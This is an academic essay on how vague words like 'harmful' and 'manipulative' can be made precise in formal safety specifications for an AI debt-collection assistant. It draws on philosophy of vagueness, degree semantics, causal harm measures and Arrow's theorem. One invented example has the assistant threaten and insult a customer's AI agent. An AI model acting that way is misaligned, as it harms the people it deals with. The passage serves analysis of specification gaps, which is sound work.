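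1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that it credits something as a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex.
3. People can reasonably rank its parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement is open to change as circumstances change, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the concept and has some grasp of their criteria.
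6. All parties trace the concept to an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that competition between the parties helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Democracy illustrates the third condition. Some people think it is mainly the majority's power to remove a government, others think it is mainly equal access to office, and others think it is mainly constant participation by citizens. Gallie added the last two conditions to answer the objection that the parties might be using one word for different things.

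Gallie also calls these concepts "persistently vague", by which he means that one proper use of such a concept is not a reliable guide to the next. This sense of "vague" has little to do with borderline cases.

"Harmful" and "manipulative" easily meet some of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. Harm, for example, can be financial, physical or emotional, and people rank these differently. But neither word strictly qualifies, because Gallie was writing about achievements, while these words condemn things, and neither has an obvious exemplar that everyone defers to. A looser definition fits better, under which a concept is essentially contested if people can have a reasoned and lasting dispute about its proper use because it expresses a value. "Manipulative" meets that definition, and so does "harmful" when people weigh kinds of harm differently. "Harmful" doesn't meet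 it in the debt-collection example, because everyone there accepts the same scale and the same range of thresholds.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

A word can also be unclear because of cases that have not come up yet. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, trace this idea to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who wrote in 1945 that most empirical concepts have open texture. A word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and asked whether it would still be a cat. A more familiar example is "mother", which was clear enough until technology allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child.

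Waismann argued that open texture differs from vagueness because more accurate rules can remedy only vagueness. We can make "tall" precise because we know to put the threshold on a scale of height, but we can't do the same for a case that nobody has imagined. Ben-Yami criticizes Waismann for treating open texture as the possibility of vagueness. The "mother" example supports this criticism, since a woman who carries another woman's egg isn't halfway along a scale from non-mother to mother.

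The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars and buses, but the legislators may never have considered a child's electric toy car. Hart argues that legislators don't know every combination of facts that will arise, so they have not fully decided what they want. They decided that quiet in the park matters more than the use of cars, but not whether it matters more than children's use of toys. Hart makes the same point about rules of reasonable care, writing that "our aim of securing people against harm is indeterminate" until we test it against actual cases. Someone who fixes a rule's meaning in advance gains certainty, but settles future questions without knowing what they will be.

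A formal predicate fixes meaning in this way. Suppose a customer has an AI agent that answers the lender's messages. The lender's assistant threatens and insults this agent until p reaches 70, and no person reads the conversation. Everyone agreed that a conversation is harmful at 60 or more, but they were thinking of conversations with people. "Manipulative" has a similar gap if the assistant's message exploits a flaw in the agent's software, because it is unclear whether the message has tricked anyone. Measuring p better or changing the threshold would not help. The lender has to decide what the rule is for, so it needs a procedure for revising the predicate and repeating the proof.

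### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main accounts and the objections to them:

- **Bypassing reason.** Manipulation gets around the target's rational deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this excludes guilt trips and peer pressure, which people do think about. If it covers every non-rational influence, it includes dressing up for a job interview.
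- **Covert influence.** Manipulation works by means that the target isn't aware of and could not easily become aware of. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing.
- **Trickery.** Manipulation leads the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello, but nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve any trick.
- **Pressure.** Manipulation raises the cost of refusing without going as far as coercion. This fits nagging, but not misdirection. Most philosophers who discuss pressure hold only that it is one form of manipulation.

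These accounts can conflict even when nobody disagrees about any fact or degree. Suppose the assistant writes, "I will message you every evening until you agree to a payment plan." It means this and hides nothing. In a second case, it writes, "I will message you twice more this week." Reviewers score both messages from 0 to 100 on the quality each account considers important, and they agree on every score. Suppose also that, as with harm, the borderline region on each scale runs from 40 to 60. All the figures are invented.

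| Account | "Every evening" | Verdict | "Twice more this week" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | 5 | Not manipulative | 5 | Not manipulative |
| Covert influence | 0 | Not manipulative | 0 | Not manipulative |
| Trickery | 0 | Not manipulative | 0 | Not manipulative |
| Pressure | 75 | Manipulative | 50 | Borderline |

The "every evening" message is not borderline on any account, and moving the thresholds between 40 and 60 changes none of the verdicts on it. People who disagree about it disagree about what manipulation is. The other message is a case of ordinary vagueness, because supporters of the pressure account can agree on what makes a message manipulative and still be unsure whether a score of 50 is enough.

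### Are rival accounts just more precisifications?

A supervaluationist might try to handle both problems together by treating each combination of an account and a threshold as one precisification of "manipulative". The formalism allows this, since each combination makes the word true or false of every message. The "every evening" message would be manipulative on some precisifications and not on others, so it would be neither true nor false that it is manipulative. To prove that the assistant is never manipulative, the engineers would have to prove it under every combination.

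But precisifications have to be *acceptable*. Someone who would put the threshold for harm at 45 can regard 55 as a reasonable choice. Philosophers of manipulation do not usually see each other's accounts this way. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the covert-influence account because manipulation is sometimes overt, and Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that the trickery account "fails where it matters most". Others try to repair an account against counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Cholbi's work suggests a way to extend the trickery account to people whose resistance has worn down, since they may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. These efforts would be puzzling if the rival accounts were equally acceptable. Neither side accepts the supervaluationist's verdict on the "every evening" message either,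 because one side thinks it is true that the message is manipulative and the other thinks it is false.

A pluralist could reply that the philosophers are wrong to be so exclusive. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation has many varieties and no single definition, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that it may be impossible to define. Gallie thought that people who recognize a concept as essentially contested will see rival uses of it as a lasting source of useful criticism of their own.

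This reply doesn't make the proposal work. Gallie's disputants learn from rival uses of a concept but still reject them. And if manipulation has several varieties, the natural conclusion is that a message is manipulative when it fits any one of them. The "every evening" message fits the pressure account, so it would be manipulative, rather than neither manipulative nor non-manipulative.

The two approaches are equivalent for a requirement that the assistant is *never* manipulative, because both forbid any message that is manipulative on any of the accounts. A cautious engineer can therefore adopt the combined requirement without deciding between them, but must still decide which accounts to include. The loosest version of the bypassing account would forbid a friendly greeting, since friendliness is a non-rational influence. Leaving that version out is sensible, but it means taking a side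 in the dispute by judging that version to be mistaken.

### Theories of vagueness and approaches to AI policy

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, use "vagueness" more broadly, for any lack of shared categories for deciding whether a system is safe. They match three theories of vagueness with approaches to AI policy. They link epistemicism with the idea that moral questions have definite but unknown answers, and so with preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. They link "ontic incomparabilism", the view that nothing in the world favours one definition of a concept over another, with value pluralism and with rejecting some systems outright. They link semantic indeterminism, the view that a word's meaning is only as definite as a community's agreement about it, with fuzziness and with attempts to make outcomes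 equitable, such as tools that measure bias against particular groups.

These links are weaker than they appear. Dobbe and colleagues suggest that, for an epistemicist, more information may help to reveal a boundary. But on Williamson's version of epistemicism, nobody can know where the boundary is, so observing more behaviour would not locate it. One can also believe that people's values are irreducibly different and that "harmful" has a sharp threshold, or the reverse.

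Dobbe and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe, and that the people a system affects need ways to object to its specification. This is convincing for the "every evening" message, where the engineers would otherwise settle a moral dispute for everyone. The need is less pressing for a conversation at p = 50, because everyone in the example already accepts any threshold from 40 to 60.

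## Choosing a scale of harm and a kind of threshold

Once the lender has decided what sort of treatment it means by "harmful", its engineers still have to choose what to measure and how much of it is too much. English adjectives are some guide, because their thresholds are set in different ways. A table is wet if there is any water on it, whereas how tall someone must be to count as tall depends on who they are being compared with. A specification that treats "harmful" like "wet" therefore counts any amount of harm, while one that treats it like "tall" needs a comparison group to set the threshold.

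### A measure and a threshold

Degree semantics treats a gradable adjective as a measure function that maps things to degrees on a scale. "Expensive", for example, maps a book to its cost. Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005) describes a scale by its degrees, its dimension (such as cost or height) and the order of the degrees. The scales for "tall" and "short" have the same degrees of height in opposite orders.

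A degree is neither true nor false, so the plain form also needs its threshold. Kennedy and McNally assume that an unpronounced element, which they call *pos*, supplies it. In simplified notation:

"x is A" is true if and only if m(x) ≥ s(A, C)

Here m(x) is the degree that the adjective A assigns to x, C is the comparison class, or the things the speaker is comparing x with, and s(A, C) is the threshold for A given C. Their example is the Mars Pathfinder mission, which isn't expensive if C contains missions to outer space, but is if C contains everything named "Pathfinder", including compasses and mountain bikes.

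In the invented debt-collection example, m(x) is the pressure score p and the threshold is t, so the engineers have to defend both the scale and the threshold they choose. The score measures an amount of pressure, whereas fuzzy logic would assign a degree of truth to "this conversation is harmful".

Some rival theories start from the plain form instead. On these theories, Kim is taller than Lee if some way of drawing the line makes Kim tall and Lee not tall. Kennedy objects that if Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm, "Kim is taller than Lee" is fine, but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong. If the comparative depends on a line between the two heights, it is hard to see why the same line wouldn't make the second sentence acceptable too. Degree semantics avoids the problem because it uses a threshold only for the plain form.

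The theory also has problems. Kennedy knows of no language in which speakers have to pronounce *pos*, and finds this deeply mysterious. Nouns and verbs can also be vague, and an account of adjectives doesn't explain why. A requirement that the assistant never "causes harm" or "manipulates" anyone contains no graded adjective, so the engineers would have to find a scale for it.

### Open and closed scales

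Kennedy and McNally classify scales by whether they have a lowest degree, a highest degree, both or neither:

| Scale | Lowest degree | Highest degree | Examples | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | No | tall, short | Depends on the comparison class |
| Closed below | Yes | No | wet, bent | Anything above the lowest degree |
| Closed above | No | Yes | pure, certain | The highest degree |
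| Closed | Yes | Yes | full, open | The highest degree, or anything above the lowest |

Adjectives like "tall" are relative, and those with a threshold at an end of the scale are absolute. Absolute adjectives include minimum-standard ones, such as "wet", and maximum-standard ones, such as "dry".

The fact that p runs from 0 to 100 doesn't show that "harmful" has a closed scale. Cost has a zero, yet "completely inexpensive" sounds odd, and Kennedy and McNally take this as evidence that, grammatically, the scale for "expensive" has no lowest degree.

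An open scale has no endpoint to serve as a threshold, so its adjectives have to be relative. In 2007 Kennedy explained the other scales by proposing a principle of interpretive economy, under which speakers rely on the conventional meanings of words as far as they can and on context only when they must. If a scale has an endpoint, speakers can use it as the threshold without relying on context.

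The principle has exceptions. Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Color Adjectives, Standards and Thresholds*, point out that something can be completely reliable, yet how reliable it must be to count as "reliable" varies with context. The principle is also hard to state exactly. *Kennedy's Measure Function Approach*, which writes it as formal code, gives every fully closed scale a threshold at the top. But "open" has a fully closed scale, and a door counts as open as soon as there is a gap.

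### Testing the words in a safety requirement

Linguists have several tests for these types. "Completely" suits adjectives whose scale has a highest degree, and "slightly" suits those with a lowest one. Comparatives help as well. If the floor is wetter than the countertop, the floor is wet, but if one rod is longer than another, neither has to be long. Finally, relative adjectives combine easily with a comparison class, as in "tall for a jockey". Applied to five words that appear in safety requirements, the tests give these results:

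| Word | "Slightly" | "Completely" | Does the comparative settle whether the plain word applies? | Comparison class | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | Natural | Odd | Doubtful | Natural | Minimum-standard or relative |
| harmless | Odd | Natural | Yes | Strained | Maximum-standard |
| safe | Odd | Natural | No | Natural | Relative, despite a highest degree |
| dangerous | Natural | Odd | No | Natural | Relative |
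| manipulative | Natural | Only in the sense of "very" | Doubtful | Natural | Probably relative |

These are armchair judgments, apart from a few examples in the literature. Hansen and Chemla's experiments on adjectives included none of the five words.

"Harmless" gives the clearest results. "It's harmless, though it does a little harm" sounds like a contradiction, and if one snake is more harmless than a second, the second isn't entirely harmless.

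It is also fairly clear that "dangerous" is relative. Hansen and Chemla conclude this from an example by the linguist Heather Burnett, in which driving from Ottawa to Toronto is more dangerous than flying, but it doesn't follow that the drive is dangerous. Kennedy and McNally accept "completely safe" but not "completely dangerous", which suggests that danger has a lowest degree, namely none. Speakers could therefore use "any danger at all" as the threshold, but apparently they don't, which is awkward for interpretive economy.

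"Harmful" is harder to classify. A slightly harmful message seems to be a harmful one, just as a partially wet table is wet. But tea may be more harmful than water without being harmful. The "slightly" test is also not decisive, because "slightly long" is acceptable when it means "slightly too long". "Slightly harmful" could likewise mean "slightly above the threshold for harm", wherever that threshold is.

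People may also disagree about whether one thing is more manipulative than another. Kennedy notes that comparatives may not be precise for words with several dimensions, such as "clever", and manipulation has several too.

Kennedy describes a rival explanation that might account for these mixed results. On this view, listeners infer a threshold from what they know about the things under discussion. Many nails are straight or nearly so, so listeners set the threshold for "straight" closer to the end of the scale. If most messages from a library do no harm, people may call a library's message "harmful" if it does any harm at all, but expect more harm before they use the word for a debt collector's message.

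### What each reading would require of the assistant

On a minimum-standard reading, the specification forbids any degree of harm above zero, so if p measures harm, the assistant must keep p at 0. Nobody has to choose between 40 and 60, and the proof is easy. But the guard would block every message that adds any pressure, probably including a polite reminder about an unpaid bill. It would also forbid conversations at p = 20, which everyone agrees are not harmful. So, in this example, "harmful" can't be a minimum-standard word on the pressure scale.

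A zero threshold makes more sense for things that are unacceptable in any amount. The lender could require zero threats of violence without losing anything worthwhile. Even then, the engineers have to decide how finely to measure. A system that rounds pressure to whole points records 0.4 as 0, so a proof that the recorded score stays at 0 doesn't show that there is no pressure.

The wording of the requirement also matters, because "not harmful" doesn't always mean "harmless". A door that isn't open is closed, but a thing that isn't large need not be small. A conversation at p = 20 is not harmful, but it isn't harmless either if "harmless" requires no pressure at all. A lender that has proved its assistant "never harmful" in the relative sense therefore shouldn't advertise it as "harmless".

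If "harmful" is read as a relative term, the specification has to name a comparison class. Suppose the lender defines "harmful" as at least 20 points above the average pressure in the class. If the class is debt-collection conversations, which average 30, the threshold is 50. If the class is all customer-service conversations, which average 5, the threshold is 25, and the assistant violates the requirement at p = 30, where everyone agrees there is no harm. The lender should therefore use debt-collection conversations.

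It should also fix the average at its value on a particular date. If collectors everywhere became harsher and the average rose to 45, the threshold would rise to 65. The assistant could then reach p = 62 without violating the specification, although everyone agrees that such a conversation is harmful.

A rule based on an average still replaces the ordinary word's meaning with a different one. Kennedy points out that we readily reject the claim that anyone slightly shorter than a person of above-average height is also above average, while the same claim about "tall" is much harder to reject. Some linguists therefore say that a tall person's height must "stand out" or *significantly* exceed the average, which fits ordinary usage better but doesn't give an engineer a number to use as a threshold.

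### Do people share the endpoints?

If absolute adjectives had the same threshold for everyone, a minimum-standard or maximum-standard word would be a good basis for a specification. Hansen and Chemla tested whether they do by showing people pairs of cartoon aliens and asking them to click on, for example, "the spotted one". People could also answer "both" or "neither". With "spotted" and "dirty", all 42 response patterns were the same. People picked an alien only when the other had no spots or dirt, and otherwise answered "both".

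The results were different for colour words. In a separate experiment on inferences, people had treated them much like "spotted". But when the aliens differed in how much of their body was a given colour, 13 people counted any substantial patch as enough, 9 required a larger one, 10 accepted only an alien that was entirely that colour, and 10 gave other patterns. So a word can behave like an absolute adjective even though speakers put its threshold in different places. "Harmful" might be such a word, and the experiment would be easy to repeat with pairs of conversations.

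The results for relative adjectives also differed from the standard theory, which predicts that people asked for "the tall one" will always choose the taller alien, since they can adjust the threshold to fit the pair. Twenty-nine people did, but 13 answered "neither" when both aliens were short. Hansen and Chemla suggest that adjectives may have a lower and an upper limit, and that context shifts the threshold only between them. The debt-collection example similarly has limits at 40 and 60, but there several thresholds are acceptable even within one context.

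Siu's *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts* challenges the idea that maximum-standard words have fixed thresholds. If "clean" means "completely clean", then "both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner" is a contradiction. Defenders of fixed thresholds usually reply that people are speaking loosely, and that the sentence is false but close enough to the truth.

Siu answers by putting the sentence inside a belief report: "Mary believes that both towels are clean but that the red one is cleaner." This can attribute a coherent belief to Mary in two ways. At a laundry where "clean" means boiled and disinfected five times, it can mean that she thinks both towels meet the company's standard. If we see Mary, an animal lover, wipe a pig's face with the blue towel and save the red one for herself, we can use the sentence to say that both are clean by her own standard, even if we don't know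 what that standard is. Siu argues that loose talk can't explain this second use, because speakers who don't know Mary's standard don't know how loosely to speak. Siu therefore proposes dropping the economy principle and letting the threshold vary.

The argument undermines the claim that the threshold is already zero in ordinary English. It doesn't rule out every account of loose talk, and engineers can still stipulate a threshold of zero. "The auditor believes that both assistants are safe, but that the newer one is safer" is ambiguous in the same way, so a safety certificate should state the threshold and whose it is.

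### What the degree of harm measures

Pressure is something the assistant does, while harm is something that happens to the customer. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, offers a way to measure harm itself. It starts with a causal model, which describes how some variables determine others, and adds a utility for each outcome and a default utility d. An action does harm only if it causes the actual outcome. The amount of harm, when positive, is

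h = min(d, u′) − u

where u is the utility of the actual outcome and u′ is the utility of the outcome that a different action would have produced. If there are several alternatives, h is the largest value that any of them gives. If the result is negative, the harm is zero.

In one of their examples, a 20% tip is customary, so the default is 0.2, but the best available outcome is worth only 0.05 to the waiter. If Alice leaves $1, worth 0.01, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The waiter is 0.19 short of the default, but no action could have avoided 0.15 of that shortfall.

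For the debt collector, suppose the customer's utility after a conversation is 100 − p, and would have been 100 if the assistant had sent nothing. Then min(d, u′) is simply d, and the harm is d − (100 − p), or zero if that is negative. The amount of harm at p = 50 depends on the default:

| Default utility d | Harm at p = 50 | Lowest whole-number score with any harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 |
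| 61 | 11 | 40 |
| 51 | 1 | 50 |
| 41 | 0 | 60 |

With a default of 100, any pressure counts as harm. The other defaults reproduce thresholds within the acceptable range. Choosing the default therefore sets the threshold, even though a minimum-standard requirement that h must never exceed zero looks exact.

The harm also depends on the alternative outcome. With a default of 61 and p = 50, the harm falls from 11 to 5 if silence would have led to a lawsuit that left the customer at 55 and no other action would have done better.

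In a companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern take the default as given in their definition. They say it would ideally vary with the context, though one value is enough for each of their examples. They also expect most causal models of harm to be small enough that one can check every possibility, which would suit a verifier.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes a rival measure that compares the actual action with a default action. It argues that, in simple cases, the strict version of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition is essentially the same as this measure, except that the definition considers every possible default action, takes the worst result and adds a cut-off at the default utility. The lender could remove that cut-off by switching to the rival measure, but would still have to decide what the assistant should have done by default,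 such as sending one polite reminder or staying silent.

### Letting a language model choose the number

Engineers could leave the words vague and let a language model interpret them, for example by telling the assistant to be only "slightly" more insistent. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested how a model turns such words into numbers. Tabach gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had it set a percentage. The test covered ten intensity words in 6,620 runs, including a few controls with exact numbers.

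At the lowest randomness setting, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50% every time. "Moderately" typically gave 45%, lower than "slightly", while "drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%. When the prompt included the current percentage, that figure generally affected the result much more than the word did. Starting from 75%, all ten words typically led to 80%. Starting from 89%, "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" led to no change because the model took no action in any run, whereas "drastically" usually raised the figure to about 91%.

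Some dependence on the starting point is reasonable, since there is less room to increase an already high figure. Tabach had no human answers for comparison, so people may not distinguish the same words clearly either. The study also didn't include an instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may just be this model's usual response to any request for an increase. Larger models might do better. But when Tabach asked for exact numbers, the model set them exactly, so engineers who have chosen a limit of 50 should put that number in the instruction.

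## Combining several kinds of harm into one degree

A debt collector can frighten a customer, cost them money, or push them into an arrangement they had no real chance to refuse, and a single pressure score can't show which of these happened. In this invented example, suppose the lender's engineers instead give every conversation separate scores from 0 to 100 for distress, financial loss and loss of autonomy. To say how harmful a conversation is overall, they need a way to combine the three scores.

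"Harmful" is then a multidimensional adjective. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) define this as an adjective whose application depends on several underlying dimensions. Their main example is "healthy", which depends on a person's heart, muscles and joints, freedom from disease and so on. An aggregation function combines the values on each dimension into an overall ranking. The plain adjective applies to anything that ranks at least as high as some reference case, so a conversation is harmful if it is at least as harmful overall as a reference conversation.

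### Arrow's theorem for kinds of harm

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied how to combine voters' rankings of several options into one ranking for society, and proved that no method meets a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden replace the voters with dimensions. For the lender's conversations, the conditions are:

1. Only the order of the conversations on each dimension matters. The method ignores the size of the gaps and never compares an amount of distress with an amount of money.
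2. The overall ranking is complete and transitive. Of any two conversations, one is at least as harmful as the other, and if A is at least as harmful as B, and B as C, then A is at least as harmful as C.
3. The method works for every possible set of scores (unrestricted domain).
4. If A is worse than B on every dimension, A is worse overall (weak Pareto).
5. Whether A is worse than B overall depends only on the scores of A and B, and not on those of any other conversation (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
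6. No dimension is a dictator, meaning that being worse on that dimension always makes a conversation worse overall.

With three or more conversations and a finite number of dimensions, no aggregation function meets all six. Three conversations are enough to see the problem:

| | Distress | Financial loss | Loss of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | A | C | B |
| Middle | B | A | C |
| Mildest | C | B | A |

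The obvious method, which ranks one outcome as worse than another if it is worse on most dimensions, can produce a circular ranking. For example, outcome A can be worse than B on distress and financial loss, B worse than C on distress and autonomy, and C worse than A on financial loss and autonomy. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French philosopher who described it in 1785.

The same three conversations also cause problems for other methods. Suppose distress and financial loss together always outweigh autonomy, so that A is worse than B. (The full proof derives a starting point like this from weak Pareto.) If A is also worse than C, that result follows distress against the other two dimensions. If A isn't worse than C, then C is at least as harmful as A, and since A is worse than B, C must be worse than B, which follows financial loss against the other two. Either way, one dimension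 has outweighed the other two, and Arrow's conditions imply that a dimension that does so for one pair of conversations does so for every pair, which makes it a dictator.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove a stronger result. If a method meets all the conditions except transitivity, it can produce a cycle through every alternative, however many there are.

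If the ranking contains a cycle, a specification can forbid one conversation and allow a worse one. Suppose the lender uses majority rule and makes B the reference conversation. The specification then forbids A as harmful, because it is worse than B, and allows C, because it is milder than B, even though C is worse than A.

### Giving up one of the conditions

Majority rule does not guarantee transitivity, and it counts every dimension equally. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that fairness is a reason to treat people's preferences equally but not a reason to treat dimensions equally, and distress may matter more than money.

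Cycles also occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by measures such as accuracy, speed and response length. On a test of formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on most measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. In 51 of 57 subjects, they found at least one set of three measures that produced a cycle. That doesn't mean most sets of three do, but an engineer can't assume that cycles occur only in theory.

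One could also give up the unrestricted domain. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority rule never produces a cycle if the rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure has one best point and performance gets worse on either side of it. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, every subject had this pattern. A verifier would have to prove that every set of conversations the assistant can produce has it too, since past data can't rule out an exception. If the engineers are also combining several people's rankings on each dimension, single-peakedness within each dimension isn't enough, because List (2002) proves in *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* that even then any procedure meeting Arrow-type conditions makes one dimension dominant.

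Giving up independence allows methods such as averaging each conversation's ranks. But Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one more model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. *HarmProfile* (2026), which measures the harmful content that leading language models produce, uses a score that similarly depends on which models are compared. Half of the score is a grade from 0 to 1, and the other half is how often a judge model rates the content as more harmful than that of three opponent models. A model's score could therefore fall because its opponents became more harmful, even if its own output didn't change. That may be acceptable for ranking models, but whether a model meets a limit on harm shouldn't depend on changes to other models.

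The ranking could instead be incomplete. Under the strong Pareto rule, A is at least as harmful as B only if it is at least as bad on every dimension. This rule needs no weights and produces no cycles, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it can't rank a conversation that scores 90 for distress and 10 for financial loss against one that scores 20 and 11, although almost everyone would call the first more harmful.

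D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the most attractive options are to relax the demand for a complete and transitive ranking or to use more than the order on each dimension. A weighted sum does the latter. If D is distress, L is financial loss and w is the weight on distress, the combined score is

h = wD + (1 − w)L

Putting the harms on a common scale gives a complete ranking without cycles, but someone has to decide how much financial loss is as bad as one point of distress. Welfare economists face a similar choice. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that Amartya Sen showed Arrow's impossibility result changes once some comparisons between different people's welfare are allowed.

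A product, such as DᵃLᵇ with fixed exponents a and b, doesn't need this exchange rate, because recording losses in pence instead of pounds multiplies every product by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. It does require scales with a true zero and no negative values. Multiplying makes much less sense for harm than for volume, because a box with no width has no volume, but a conversation that causes extreme distress and no financial loss would also score 0. Fuzzy logic's functions for combining numbers, called t-norms, apply to degrees of truth rather than amounts of harm.

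### Units and scales

A weighted sum can give the opposite verdict if someone changes the units of one dimension. Suppose the lender gives distress and financial loss equal weight and first counts each £10 lost as one point, then switches to £5 per point:

| Conversation | Distress | Money lost | h at £10 per point | h at £5 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | £200 | 45 | 55 |
| Y | 40 | £450 | 42.5 | 65 |

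X is more harmful when financial loss is scored at £10 per point, but Y is more harmful at £5 per point. The change also takes X past a threshold of 50, although nothing different has happened to the customer. The engineers can undo the effect by halving the weight on financial loss. A weight therefore means nothing without its units, so the specification should include them, for example "£10 of loss counts as much as one point of distress".

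Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, distinguish three types of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. An interval scale also allows comparisons between differences, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another, as with mass. The lender may well need all three. Money lost, the easy case, has a ratio scale, a good questionnaire might measure distress on an interval scale, and reviewers may only be able to rank losses of autonomy.

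The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved an impossibility theorem for such mixtures. Suppose the dimensions fall into two or more groups, each with its own type of scale, and amounts in different groups aren't comparable. Besides a complete and transitive ranking, unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, the theorem assumes that:

- conversations with equal scores on every dimension are equally harmful (Pareto indifference);
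- if one conversation is more harmful than another, it stays more harmful after any sufficiently small change in their scores (continuity);
- the overall ranking doesn't change when someone rescales a group in a way that its type of scale allows (informational invariance).

Any method that meets all these conditions makes one group decide everything, and the other groups can't even break ties.

A case with two dimensions shows roughly why. Suppose distress is only ordinal, and X has more distress but less financial loss than Y and is worse overall. Any numbers in the right order represent the distress equally well, so we can shrink the gap in distress almost to nothing and X must still be worse. By continuity, X is at least as harmful as Y even when the gap is zero. But the two then have the same distress, so Y's greater financial loss doesn't make it worse. If Y is worse overall instead,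 shrinking the figures for financial loss leads to the same problem for distress.

Hedden and Nebel consider dropping continuity. The lender could then give distress absolute priority and use financial loss only to break ties, but the slightest extra distress would outweigh the loss of a house. They find such priorities too extreme for many concepts. They also don't want to rely on direct comparisons between dimensions, since it seems nonsensical to compare how much someone knows with how much pleasure they feel.

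Hedden and Nebel reply that informational invariance treats two kinds of change as the same. If every figure for financial loss doubles, the lender may have switched from £10 per point to £5, or customers may really have lost twice as much. The overall ranking should ignore a change of units, but there is no general reason for it to ignore a real change. Khmelnitskaya's framework doesn't distinguish the two because it contains only numbers. Hedden and Nebel replace the numbers with degrees, such as £200, which are the same whatever unit we use to record them. The invariance condition would then mean that certain real changes can never affect the ranking, so they reject it as a general requirement. Without it, many aggregation functions become possible, including sums.

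This reply is a convincing defence of combining dimensions, but Hedden and Nebel say they aren't defending any particular method of doing so. If reviewers can only describe a loss of autonomy as slight, moderate or severe, someone still has to decide whether "severe" should count twice as much as "moderate" or ten times as much.

### Borderline cases that come from the weights

Suppose a conversation scores 70 for distress and 20 for financial loss, leaving autonomy aside, and any weight on distress from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable. The combined score is 70w + 20(1 − w), or 20 + 50w:

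| Weight on distress | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Harmful if the threshold is 50? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

This conversation would still be a borderline case even if everyone agreed on a threshold of exactly 50 and accepted the scores of 70 and 20, because agreeing on the threshold removes only one source of vagueness.

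The weights also make comparisons vague. With a single pressure score, a conversation at 51 was definitely more harmful than one at 50. But compare the conversation at 70 and 20 with one at 45 on both dimensions. The second has a combined score of 45 at every weight, so the first is more harmful if w is above 0.5 and less harmful if it is below.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden show that even a comparison can generate a sorites argument. An example for harm holds financial loss at 30, raises distress one point at a time, and compares each resulting conversation with the one at 45 for both. When distress is 51, the conversation is less harmful at every acceptable weight. When distress is 80, it is at least as harmful at every acceptable weight. In between, the answer depends on the weight, and no single point of distress seems to make the difference.

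D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a sentence determinately true if it is true on every admissible aggregation function. They don't say that truth itself requires this, so their account is compatible with supervaluationism, epistemicism or degrees of truth. A verifier who wants to guarantee that a sentence is determinately true has to check every acceptable weight as well as every acceptable threshold.

Grinsell (2017), in *Semantic Indecision*, goes further and argues that vagueness comes from the difficulties of combining criteria. If A seems as healthy as B, and B as C, A may still not seem as healthy as C, and Grinsell attributes this to Arrow's theorem. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that the theorem is about being exactly as healthy, whereas the sorites relies on looking about as healthy. Undetectable differences can add up, which explains the failure without Arrow's theorem. Their objection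 seems right, and "harmful" was already vague when pressure was the only dimension, with no other criteria to combine it with.

Engineers might try to settle the weights by fitting them to labelled examples. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) did this for a system that decides whether an AI model should answer a request. A language model lists the possible effects of answering. The system adds these up, counting benefits against harms and weighting each effect by its likelihood, its severity, whether it would be immediate and the kind of harmful action involved. Li and colleagues fitted the system's 28 parameters to 500 requests, half of them harmful.

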